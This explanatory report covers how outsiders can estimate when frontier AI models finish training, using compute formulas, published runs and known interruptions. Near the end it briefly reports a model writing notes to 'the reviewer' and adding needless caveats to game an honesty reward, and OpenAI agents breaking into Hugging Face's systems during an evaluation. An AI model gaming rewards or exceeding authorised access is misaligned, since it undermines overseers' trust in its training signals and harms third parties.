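# Forecasting When Frontier AI Models Finish Training: What Public Signals Show

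## What it means for a frontier model to finish training

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Nearly all of them today are large language models, neural networks that produce text and code and, increasingly, operate software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) train them by running thousands of specialised chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands, for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside the network so that its predictions improve. The companies announce when a model goes on sale but rarely when the main computation began or ended, so outsiders have to estimate those dates.

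People want to know when training finishes because a trained model can exist for weeks or months before the public sees it. Anyone forecasting AI capabilities needs to know which trained models are still unreleased. Evaluators need to have their tests ready in time, and OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on how to evaluate the coming generation of models before anyone uses them. Some legal deadlines also depend on the progress of training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or after the provider knows that it will.

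### The life of a model

Most research computing goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final runs behind released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclose the spending, the estimated shares are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and other research. These are shares of spending; the final runs' share of the computation performed is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Companies experiment first because mistakes are expensive to discover in a large run. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a data centre at full load is doing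 a final run.

Pretraining comes next. In this run, the first and usually the longest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large dataset. The result is the base model. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, described base models to the journalist Timothy B. Lee in December 2024 as "mostly autocomplete models". A base model given a question may well continue with another question.

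The length of a training run depends on its size, its computing capacity and its utilisation, which is the share of the chips' rated peak speed that it achieves. Forecasters measure size in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Because chips differ in speed, they measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of the older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that one H100 is equivalent to about three A100s, which makes GPT-4's cluster roughly 8,300 H100-equivalents. An H100's rated peak is just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, but no run reaches its chips' peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other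 chips. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining at the Chinese companies and less for reinforcement learning.

The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how long each phase takes. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and then 35 days on 1,024, at 41% utilisation. These durations do not carry over to a frontier run, because Olmo 3 is far smaller than a frontier model and the team had already settled its recipe on smaller models. The order of events does carry over, as do some practices, such as ending a run before the planned token count. The team had planned to train on 5.93 trillion tokens and stopped at 5.5 trillion.

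Many developers now train models on better or newer data between pretraining and post-training. Researchers mostly call this stage midtraining, and SpaceXAI's term, supplemental training, seems to cover much the same thing. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe developers using it to raise data quality, adjust the learning rate and lengthen the text a model can handle at once. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) and *OctoThinker* (2025) both note that the term has no standard definition, and both define it as a stage smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining was much smaller than its pretraining. It used 100 billion tokens and took about a day and a half, and training on longer texts took roughly another day.

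Post-training turns the base model into a product. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, often tune it towards responses that people or other models prefer, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. This phase is harder to time from outside than pretraining, because a pretraining run has a planned number of tokens, while post-training continues until the developer is satisfied with the results or unwilling to spend longer on them. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times with different settings, lost at least a day to unstable hardware, and took about nine days in all. After the release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1. Epoch AI says that, for larger models, scaling up post-training takes a lot of experimentation, and good data for it takes time to design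 and collect.

Safety testing, internal use and release come last, but the stages can overlap. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5, a SpaceXAI model, was already in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla on 28 June 2026 while reinforcement learning continued. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its launch on 8 July. For its successor, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) mentions testing both before and after deployment. Release can also be partial, as when SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 to programmers on 12 August and left its consumer apps for later.

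Few of these phases leave a public date behind.

| Phase | What an outsider could in principle observe |
|---|---|
| Small experiments | Almost nothing; the hardware looks as busy as it does during a final run |
| Pretraining | Occasionally an announcement of the start or end; a published data cutoff, which gives an earliest possible end |
| Supplemental training | The date of the newest data used, if the company gives it |
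| Post-training | Sometimes its start; its end is often unclear even inside the company |
| Safety testing | The publication date of the test results |
| Internal use | An announcement or leak of a private test |
| Release | The exact day |

A model's data cutoff sets the earliest date its training could have ended. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives January 2026 as the cutoff for pretraining data and June 2026 for the newest data in supplemental training. Supplemental training therefore ended no earlier than June, at most about ten weeks before the August release.

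### Why "finished" is ambiguous

On 25 May 2026 Musk posted that V9-Medium, the 1.5-trillion-parameter model behind Grok 4.5, "has finished training". Finance.ua's *Маск готує запуск Grok V9* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Musk also wrote that fine-tuning was under way, that reinforcement learning would start within days, and that the supplementary training had included a lot of data from Cursor, an AI coding tool, with "more to come". So "finished" meant the end of pretraining plus some supplementary training. Pretraining itself had ended earlier, on a date Musk did not give.

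Musk's statements about Grok 4.8 are less clear. In mid-September 2026, he expected the model to finish its initial training that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026). Some seven or eight weeks later he wrote "Training (aka pre-training) is done", adding that the fine-tuning data had needed a lot of cleaning and that the model was now in reinforcement learning. If initial training means pretraining, it may have ended on schedule in September, with the following weeks spent cleaning the data, or it may have overrun by weeks. The November post doesn't say when pretraining ended, so either is possible. Press summaries can add to the confusion. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* says pretraining ended after the fine-tuning data was cleaned, but the post it quotes does not support that order. As of 10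 November, the model had no general release date, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

Careful technical writers run into the same problem. Ettinger and colleagues say in one line that pretraining took about 47 days, including midtraining and the long-text stage. Their figures for the first phase alone add up to 44.5 days.

Hardware can also confuse forecasts, because a cluster can hold several runs at once and chips can join a run partway through. The Olmo team split its 1,024 chips between two midtraining runs, and later among four fine-tuning runs. Olmo 3 started on 512 chips, and an observer who assumed it would stay at that number would have forecast about 80 days of pretraining, nearly double the actual time.

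A new product name doesn't always mean a new base model, because a developer can train one base further in several directions and sell each result as a new product. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if the claim is right, GPT-5's pretraining had already been over for more than a year in the first half of 2025. Version numbers don't reliably show whether the base has changed either. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6 as an extension of Grok 4.5 within the same 1.5-trillion-parameter family, which suggests a shared base. But Grok 4.7 has a larger base than Grok 4.6, according to Cursor, which helped train Grok 4.7.

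### One model, three completion dates

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron. Both are invented, and so are the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Pretraining starts |
| 10 May | Pretraining ends |
| 29 May | Supplemental training on newer code and documents ends |
| 1 June | Fine-tuning starts, followed by reinforcement learning |
| 6 July | Employees begin to use Heron |
| 24 July | The last reinforcement learning run before launch ends |
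| 18 August | Public release |

An engineer on the pretraining team would say that Heron finished training on 10 May. The chief executive, announcing the model that the post-training team is about to receive, could fairly say 29 May. A safety evaluator who needs the version that customers will get would say 24 July. None of these answers is misleading, but they span 75 days. Release comes 100 days after the engineer's date, 81 days after the chief executive's and 25 days after the evaluator's. A forecast that Heron would "finish training by 30 June" is correct by the engineer's and chief executive's dates but wrong by the evaluator's.

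A forecast therefore has to specify which phase it covers. Here, "completion date" means the day pretraining of a given base model ends, unless another phase is named. "Release lag" means the time from that day until any model built on that base is first publicly available, which for Heron is 100 days. For Grok 4.5, the lag was at least 44 days, counting from Musk's post of 25 May, plus however long the supplemental training had taken.

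The end of pretraining is a practical choice because pretraining needs a great deal of hardware for a long time, and its length depends, at least roughly, on physical quantities that outsiders can try to measure. The end of post-training depends much more on what the developer thinks of the latest test scores.

### From capacity to release

Estimating a completion date from outside depends on separate claims that the computing capacity is ready, the run has started, the run will last a certain time, the run has ended, and the model has been released. Each claim needs its own evidence, because it can be false even when the one before it is true.

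A developer with enough chips for a large training run may still not start one. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. He also thought it "would be pretty irresponsible" to use about half the company's chips on one run for three months, since OpenAI needed them for experiments and for serving users. Transformer reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A run can also start before all of its chips are available, as Olmo 3's did with half the chips it eventually used. The opening date of a data centre is therefore only a loose guide to when training starts, which can be earlier or later.

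A completion date estimated from a start date and a training length includes the errors in both. If training starts three weeks later than estimated, it also finishes three weeks later, even if the estimated length is exactly right. The error in length can be large, because a developer may add chips, cut the planned number of tokens or lose days to crashes.

A developer may finish training a model and never release it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, found that it performed well, and did not release it. A forecaster therefore can't treat the lack of a release as proof that training is unfinished. Once a model is on sale, however, pretraining of its base has certainly ended, so the release date is the latest possible date for the end of pretraining. An executive's statement that pretraining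 is done can replace inferences about the earlier stages, provided that the executive and the forecaster mean the same thing by "done".

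## Calculating how long a run takes from its compute

A run's size, its chips and their utilisation combine into one formula for its length:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × share of time running)

The last term accounts for the hours when training is paused, for instance while engineers replace a failed chip and restart from a saved copy.

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, averages 3.15 × 10¹⁹ operations a second if it runs 90% of the time at 35% utilisation. That is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day. A run's length in days is its total compute divided by this daily figure.

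| Size of run (FLOP) | Length on this cluster |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 37 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 110 days |
| 9 × 10²⁶ | 331 days |

For scale, Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A training run takes twice as long at half the utilisation. Doubling the number of chips would halve its length if utilisation stayed the same, but utilisation usually falls somewhat in a bigger cluster because the chips spend more time exchanging data.

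A training run's total FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, a rule of thumb that *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applies to GPT-3. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model. The rule slightly underestimates the total because it omits some calculations, mainly those that relate the tokens of a text to one another.

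Many recent models need a further adjustment because they use a mixture-of-experts design. These models contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them, so the formula should count only the parameters that each token uses. Trinity Large, an open model from the American start-up Arcee AI, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Using the total in the formula would overestimate the run's compute about thirtyfold.

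### Which inputs an outsider can see

| Input | Sometimes public | Usually private |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Parameters and tokens, for models with a technical report | Both, for nearly all closed models |
| Chips | The approximate capacity of a data centre | How many of its chips work on this run |
| Peak speed | The manufacturer's rating | The number format, which can change the rating by a factor of two |
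| Utilisation | Figures from a few open developers | The figure for this run |
| Share of time running | Very little | The log of stops and restarts |

Even the peak speed taken from a chip's data sheet depends on a private choice, the number format used in training. Chips of the H100's generation and later do arithmetic about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but less precisely. Arcee's team had planned to use an 8-bit format for much of Trinity Large, but went back to 16 bits after their first runs became unstable, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders could not have seen this change at the time.

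Total FLOP is even harder to estimate, and a company's previous model is a poor guide to it, since GPT-5 apparently used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Cottier and colleagues often found chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) easier to estimate than the length of a run, but they still treated chip-hours as uncertain by about a factor of three.

Because the formula multiplies and divides its inputs, their errors compound. Suppose a forecaster estimating the length of the 110-day run is 90% confident of knowing the total FLOP to within a factor of 2, the chip count to within a factor of 1.5 and the utilisation to within a factor of 1.4. If those errors are independent, the combined 90% range is a factor of about 2.4 in each direction, or 46 to 263 days. These margins are hypothetical and seem, if anything, too narrow for a closed model.

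### Runs that published the answer

The formula is only worth using if it works when the inputs are known. A few developers have published enough to check.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model from December 2024, is the clearest case. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion parameters in use per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both the report and DeepSeek's later hardware paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), give a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same speed at this kind of arithmetic. With 35% utilisation and 90% running time, as in the worked example, the formula gives 59 days. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, which is 54 days on that cluster.

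That is a good result, with some qualifications. DeepSeek published chip-hours and a rate (3.7 days per trillion tokens) but no start and end dates, so the figures may leave out days when the cluster sat idle. The run was also unusually smooth, as the team never had to go back to an earlier saved copy. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and utilisation was 34% measured against the 16-bit peak but about half that against the 8-bit peak. A forecaster who had correctly guessed the number format, doubled the peak speed and kept utilisation at 35% would have predicted a run of about a month.

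The formula is much less accurate for Trinity Large. The model uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which required about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of DeepSeek-V3's total. Arcee trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which VentureBeat describes as roughly twice as fast as the H100's generation. With the same assumptions as before, the formula gives 12 days, but Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that pretraining took 33 days.

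The missing factor is mostly utilisation. Thirty-three days on those chips works out at about 11% of peak, including any stoppages. One reason is that the chips were new, and some versions of PyTorch, the software underneath the training code, ran slowly on them or didn't fully support them. *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026), a set of slides by one of the engineers, reports that a single upgrade reduced utilisation by 10%. The model's sparse design probably mattered more. Atkins thought that the same run on the H100's generation "probably would have taken two to three months". If he meant the same number of chips, that is 8 to 12% of their peak, so Arcee's utilisation would have been low even on mature hardware.

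Utilisation can be this low at frontier developers too. SpaceXAI's was reportedly 11%, and at that level the 110-day run in the worked example would take 351 days.

It is unclear whether the 33 days include several early attempts, described by Sirovatka and colleagues, in which the model stopped improving and the team had to change the design. If Atkins counted them, the successful run was shorter and its utilisation higher. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* repeats the figure without clarifying this. The sources also give different token counts. Sirovatka's slides give 20 trillion, the size of the dataset the company had prepared, but according to the technical report the team used 17 trillion of it.

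The speed also changed during the run. The team increased the batch size after 4.9 trillion tokens to use the chips more efficiently, and a later software upgrade raised the speed by about 5%. An insider extrapolating from the first week would have predicted too late a finish.

The comparison also includes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI puts that model's compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Olmo 3, the published chip counts and days work out to just under a million chip-hours. The formula column below uses the same 35% and 90% for every run.

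| Model | FLOP | Chip-hours from the formula | Chip-hours reported or implied | Share of 16-bit peak achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 million | 2.7 million | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 33.5 million | 30.8 million | 34% |
| Olmo 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.93 million | 0.98 million | 30% |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.58 million | 1.62 million | 11% |

For three of the four runs, the formula's estimate is within 10% of the actual duration. The inputs available for closed models aren't good enough to expect that accuracy. For Trinity, the estimate is too short by almost a factor of three. An outsider who knew the model's size, dataset and exact number of chips would still have expected training to finish about three weeks before it did.

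Olmo 3 also shows how a published utilisation figure can mislead. The team reported 41%, but the six-times rule gives an average of 30% over the whole of pretraining. Part of the gap is work that the rule leaves out, and part is presumably time when the run was stopped or slow. A forecaster who uses the 41% and omits the last term of the formula will predict too early a finish date.

A developer may also fix the length of a run first and then design a model to fit it. Arcee AI wrote that the money it had set aside for the machines covered "just over 30 days", and that this was why it made the model so sparse. In that case, the length of the booking would have given a better forecast than a calculation based on the model's parameters.

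### How long frontier runs have lasted

A forecaster who lacks the inputs can use the length of earlier runs instead. Epoch AI regressed the logarithm of training time on publication date for 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it was published. It found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. For notable AI models of every kind since 2010, many of them small, it found a factor of 1.2 a year. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, with the rest coming from more and faster chips.

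The individual entries in Epoch AI's table of training times tell a slightly different story.

| Model | Published | FLOP | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 32 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
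| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

Runs got much longer between 2020 and 2023, but in these entries they stopped getting longer after that. The full table has six models above 10²⁵ FLOP (the four most recent models listed above, plus Mistral Large and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B), and all six took between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time. If the length of its run had followed the 1.4-times trend from GPT-4, it would have taken about six months.

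Six runs is a small sample, and some of the numbers are uncertain. Cottier and colleagues took training times from each model's original publication "where possible", but OpenAI never published GPT-4's. The 95 days in the table is the midpoint of the leaked range of 90 to 100. The round figures for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3 also look like estimates. If someone estimated a model's compute from its training time, or the reverse, comparing the formula with that model doesn't test it. Trinity and DeepSeek-V3 are more useful checks because their parameter and token counts come from the developers and don't depend on training time.

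The larger problem is missing models. The trend includes only models whose training time Epoch AI has estimated, and closed developers have mostly stopped releasing the information needed for an estimate. The table has no model from Anthropic, no Gemini language model after 1.0 Ultra and no OpenAI model after GPT-4. Its newest entry is LG's EXAONE 4.0, a mid-sized Korean model from July 2025 that took 133 days to train. The newer published training times come from open developers, with 33 days for Trinity Large and about 45 days for the main phase of Olmo 3. Both runs used hundreds of times less compute than Grok 3.

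Developers who publish their training times tend to have smaller budgets, and it is hard to say which way this biases the trend. A developer with a small budget may book chips for only a short time, as Arcee did, or train for a long time on few chips. EXAONE 4.0 used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute but took six weeks longer to train.

Epoch AI's fitted trend implies runs of roughly seven months for the largest models of late 2026, while the flat stretch since 2023 suggests about three. For a run with a known start date, this changes the forecast completion date by four months. Three months seems the better central guess, since every recorded run of this size took about that long. But the latest of those runs is Grok 3, so the forecast range should still include seven months.

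### The economic limit on run length

There is also a theoretical argument that runs can't keep getting longer. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a certain deadline. Starting early gives the run more time, but starting late lets the developer buy better chips, because the computing power a dollar buys keeps rising.

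Let g be the yearly rate of that improvement, T the deadline and S the start. Chips bought at time S deliver computing power in proportion to e^(gS), and they run for T − S years, so the total by the deadline is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Differentiating with respect to S and setting the result to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best length is

T − S = 1/g

Considering a one-day delay gives the same result. Starting a day later loses one day of training but makes each remaining day more productive by a small fraction. Waiting is worthwhile only if enough days remain for these improvements to add up to more than the lost day. The gain equals the loss when the run is exactly 1/g long.

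The answer therefore depends on what counts as improvement. Sevilla and colleagues work through several cases.

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined yearly rate | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

These cases assume that the developer can't add chips during a run. If it can, growing budgets stop being a reason to wait to start, because new money can buy chips for the current run. Better algorithms remain a reason, since a developer largely commits to its training recipe at the start. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case with all three kinds of improvement and chips added mid-run, which gives 10.2 months.

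Epoch AI has since redone the chips-and-algorithms case with newer estimates. It assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and computing power per dollar by a factor of 1.35. As continuous rates those are 1.10 and 0.30, which sum to 1.40, so the limit on run length is 1 divided by 1.40, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Uncertainty in both rates gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run lengths keep growing by 1.4 times a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

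How much does a developer lose by ignoring the optimum? Putting Epoch AI's rates back into the formula gives the following.

| Run length | Useful compute by the deadline, relative to the best |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Useful compute changes very little with run length near the 8.6-month optimum. A developer that trains for six months instead loses about 6% of its useful compute and can start ten or eleven weeks later. A developer that trains for a year loses about as much. So the model gives no strong reason to expect runs of 8.6 months, and only a mild one to rule out runs of a year. It starts to constrain run length only well beyond a year.

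### Do developers behave this way?

Past behaviour fits the theory badly. If developers timed their runs to get better hardware, they would mostly use new chips, and longer runs would tend to use older ones. In records of 95 runs up to early 2023, the average run used a type of chip that had been out for about two and a half years, and run length had no consistent relationship with hardware quality. The results were much the same for the most expensive runs. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that progress in chips and algorithms was too hard to predict for anyone to plan a run around it.

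New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a developer that waits an extra month usually gets the same chips a month later. But a developer that owns its chips keeps using them after the run, so buying them late for a short run is less wasteful. Renting favors late, short runs even more. Sevilla and colleagues accept that a developer renting a small part of a cloud company's capacity should wait as long as it can and then train briefly on very many chips.

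They answer the objection that developers don't optimise run length by arguing that many companies start runs at different times. In any given quarter, the biggest model will come from whichever company started closest to the best moment, whether or not it planned to, and companies whose runs are much too long or too short will fall behind. This is a reasonable defence of an upper limit, but it is little help in estimating the length of ordinary runs. The six largest runs on record took about three months each, far less than 8.6 months.

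Developers probably weigh how much the model is still improving against the customers and attention they would lose by releasing it later. Atkins gave a version of this reasoning when he explained why Arcee had wanted the faster chips. After two or three months on the older ones, he said, "we're in a completely new generation of models." He worried that competitors would have moved on. That is also a reason to keep runs short, and a stronger one than the price of chips.

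The longest language model training run in Epoch AI's table is 180 days, for Falcon-180B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. That is consistent with a limit of 8.6 months, but also with almost any other limit above six months, so it isn't a direct test. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, for 296 days, so a developer with a good enough reason can go past the optimum.

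### What a ceiling does to a forecast

A ceiling on run length rules out the most extreme possibilities but leaves most of the uncertainty. The earlier example had a central estimate of 110 days and a 90% range of 46 to 263. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle half of the probability lies between 77 and 157 days. Ruling out everything above 8.6 months removes only about 5% of the probability. This lowers the median to about 107 days and shifts the middle half to between 75 and 148 days. A ceiling of 14.2 months, the top of Epoch AI's interval, changes almost nothing. Learning the true utilisation or number of chips would narrow the range far more.

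The ceiling is more useful as a warning when the formula gives a very long run. On the cluster in the worked example, 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 331 days, more than three times as long as any of the six largest runs on record. A run that long is possible, and by the economic argument alone it would waste only about 3% of the useful compute, but a wrong input is the more likely explanation. The developer may have more chips than the forecaster knows about, or may be planning a smaller run. 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8.6 months, or about 2.5 × 10²⁶ in 90 days.

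## Runs that were interrupted, paused or abandoned

The formula for a run's length assumes that training continues until the model has processed the planned number of tokens. Its last term, the share of time running, accounts only for short stoppages. Developers also return to earlier checkpoints, start late, pause to fix their security, and sometimes abandon a model.

| Time added | Usual cause | Example |
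|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | A chip, network or software failure | Llama 3's 466 interruptions in 54 days |
| Days to weeks | Instability, a return to a saved copy, a short safety pause | Three days of training that Anthropic discarded in February 2026 |
| Months | A restart with a new recipe, or a postponed start | OpenAI's Orion, according to anonymous accounts |
| No end date | The developer abandons the run or the model | Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, apparently after pretraining |

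### Failed chips and networks

The chips in a large run usually work in step, so one failure can stop all of them. Engineers then remove the faulty machine, reload the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and repeat the work done since it was saved. *MoFa* (2025), which describes a method for predicting pretraining performance, divides elapsed time into useful training, starting up, recovering from failures and saving checkpoints. The share spent on useful training is the last term of the formula.

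*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining, or about one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so the interruptions took up less than five and a half days in total, an average of under 17 minutes each. A forecaster who assumes 90% running time doesn't need to add more time for them.

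Bigger clusters fail more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips at Meta, and 2.7 hours for Llama 3 on 16,000. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips and each still delayed the run by 17 minutes, a run on 100,000 chips would stop after every 24 minutes of training and spend only 59% of its time running. The 110-day run in the worked example would take about 168 days. That is probably too pessimistic, because in Meta's figures a job on sixteen times as many chips failed only about three times as often. Developers with clusters of this size also have a strong reason to speed up recovery.

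Some faults slow a run without stopping it. *TrainMover* cites a finding that competing background programs and network problems can slow training by about 35% on average. Such slowdowns lower utilisation but don't appear in counts of interruptions.

Developers who share a cluster can also lose time waiting for free machines. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models whose developers started training on a brand-new cluster that still needed repairs and tests. Once the cluster opened to other users, every restarted job had to queue. The report gives 36 and 49 days of effective training for the two smaller models and says that hardware failures "slightly increased" the real time. A published training time can therefore be shorter than the calendar time, and it isn't always clear which of the two a developer means.

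### Going back to a saved copy

Training can go wrong even when the hardware is working. The model's error may jump and stay high, or the model may learn an unwanted behavior. The developer then returns to a checkpoint saved before the problem began, and loses the training done since then as well as the time spent finding the cause. DeepSeek never had to do this with DeepSeek-V3, while Arcee made several early attempts at Trinity Large before it changed the design.

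Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of the reinforcement learning run for its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

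In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks models practise on and the software that scores them. The freeze lasted about a month, during which Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of the environments as faulty. It doesn't say whether any training run stopped, so the freeze may have delayed its models by a month or not at all.

Outsiders learned of both events on 31 August, months after they happened. Neither would have changed the completion date, but a forecast of the release date could have been wrong by weeks.

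### Orion and Behemoth

Orion was OpenAI's internal name for the model it released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. In a video OpenAI published that April, team members said they had started the training run with technical problems unresolved. They said they had also spent part of the run looking for a bug that turned out to be in PyTorch. OpenAI has not published the run's start and end dates.

The remaining details come from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had done at least two large, months-long training runs for the project, and that the results fell short of researchers' hopes. If that is right, it is the best-known case of a frontier developer having to try again at full scale. Understanding AI quotes The Information as reporting that Orion was better than OpenAI's earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

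In December, SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was keeping Orion in-house to produce training data for smaller models and to judge their output. OpenAI released Orion in February, so anyone who had concluded in December that it would not be released was wrong.

It is still unclear whether GPT-4.5's pretraining itself disappointed. The model had a poor reception, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. In November 2026, however, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models, which is their average error in predicting text they have not seen. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5 scores about as well as GPT-5.5, a much later model, while GPT-5.2 is little better than GPT-4. Changes in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison. If the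 comparison roughly holds, GPT-4.5's pretraining worked, and the disappointment was about what customers could do with the model.

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training. It reported 288 billion parameters in use per token, a data mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens, and 32,000 chips each running at 390 trillion operations a second. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would need 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 53 days by the formula if the chips ran 90% of the time. Meta was already using Behemoth to help train its smaller Llama 4 models, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected a release by the summer.

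The Wall Street Journal reported in May, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model. In July the New York Times, also citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had finished feeding data into Behemoth but was holding it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. If that report is correct, the calculation may have been about right for pretraining but no help in predicting the release.

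Claude 3.5 Opus reportedly finished training too, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had reached internal tests before the company reportedly shelved its release. Both products were abandoned, but a forecast that their pretraining would finish could still have been correct. There is much less public evidence of a frontier developer giving up partway through pretraining. The anonymous account of Orion's earlier run may be the closest example.

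### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the following months. Nearly all of the paused training was reinforcement learning, which, unlike pretraining, may involve the model running code and using other tools.

| What stopped | Phase | Has it ended? | When outsiders could know |
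|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Post-training | Yes, after two weeks | A hint by 30 July, details on 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Post-training | Yes, on 28 August | From 18 August, while it was still on hold |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | Reinforcement learning; pretraining unclear | Yes, on 1 October | The start in late September, the end on 23 October |
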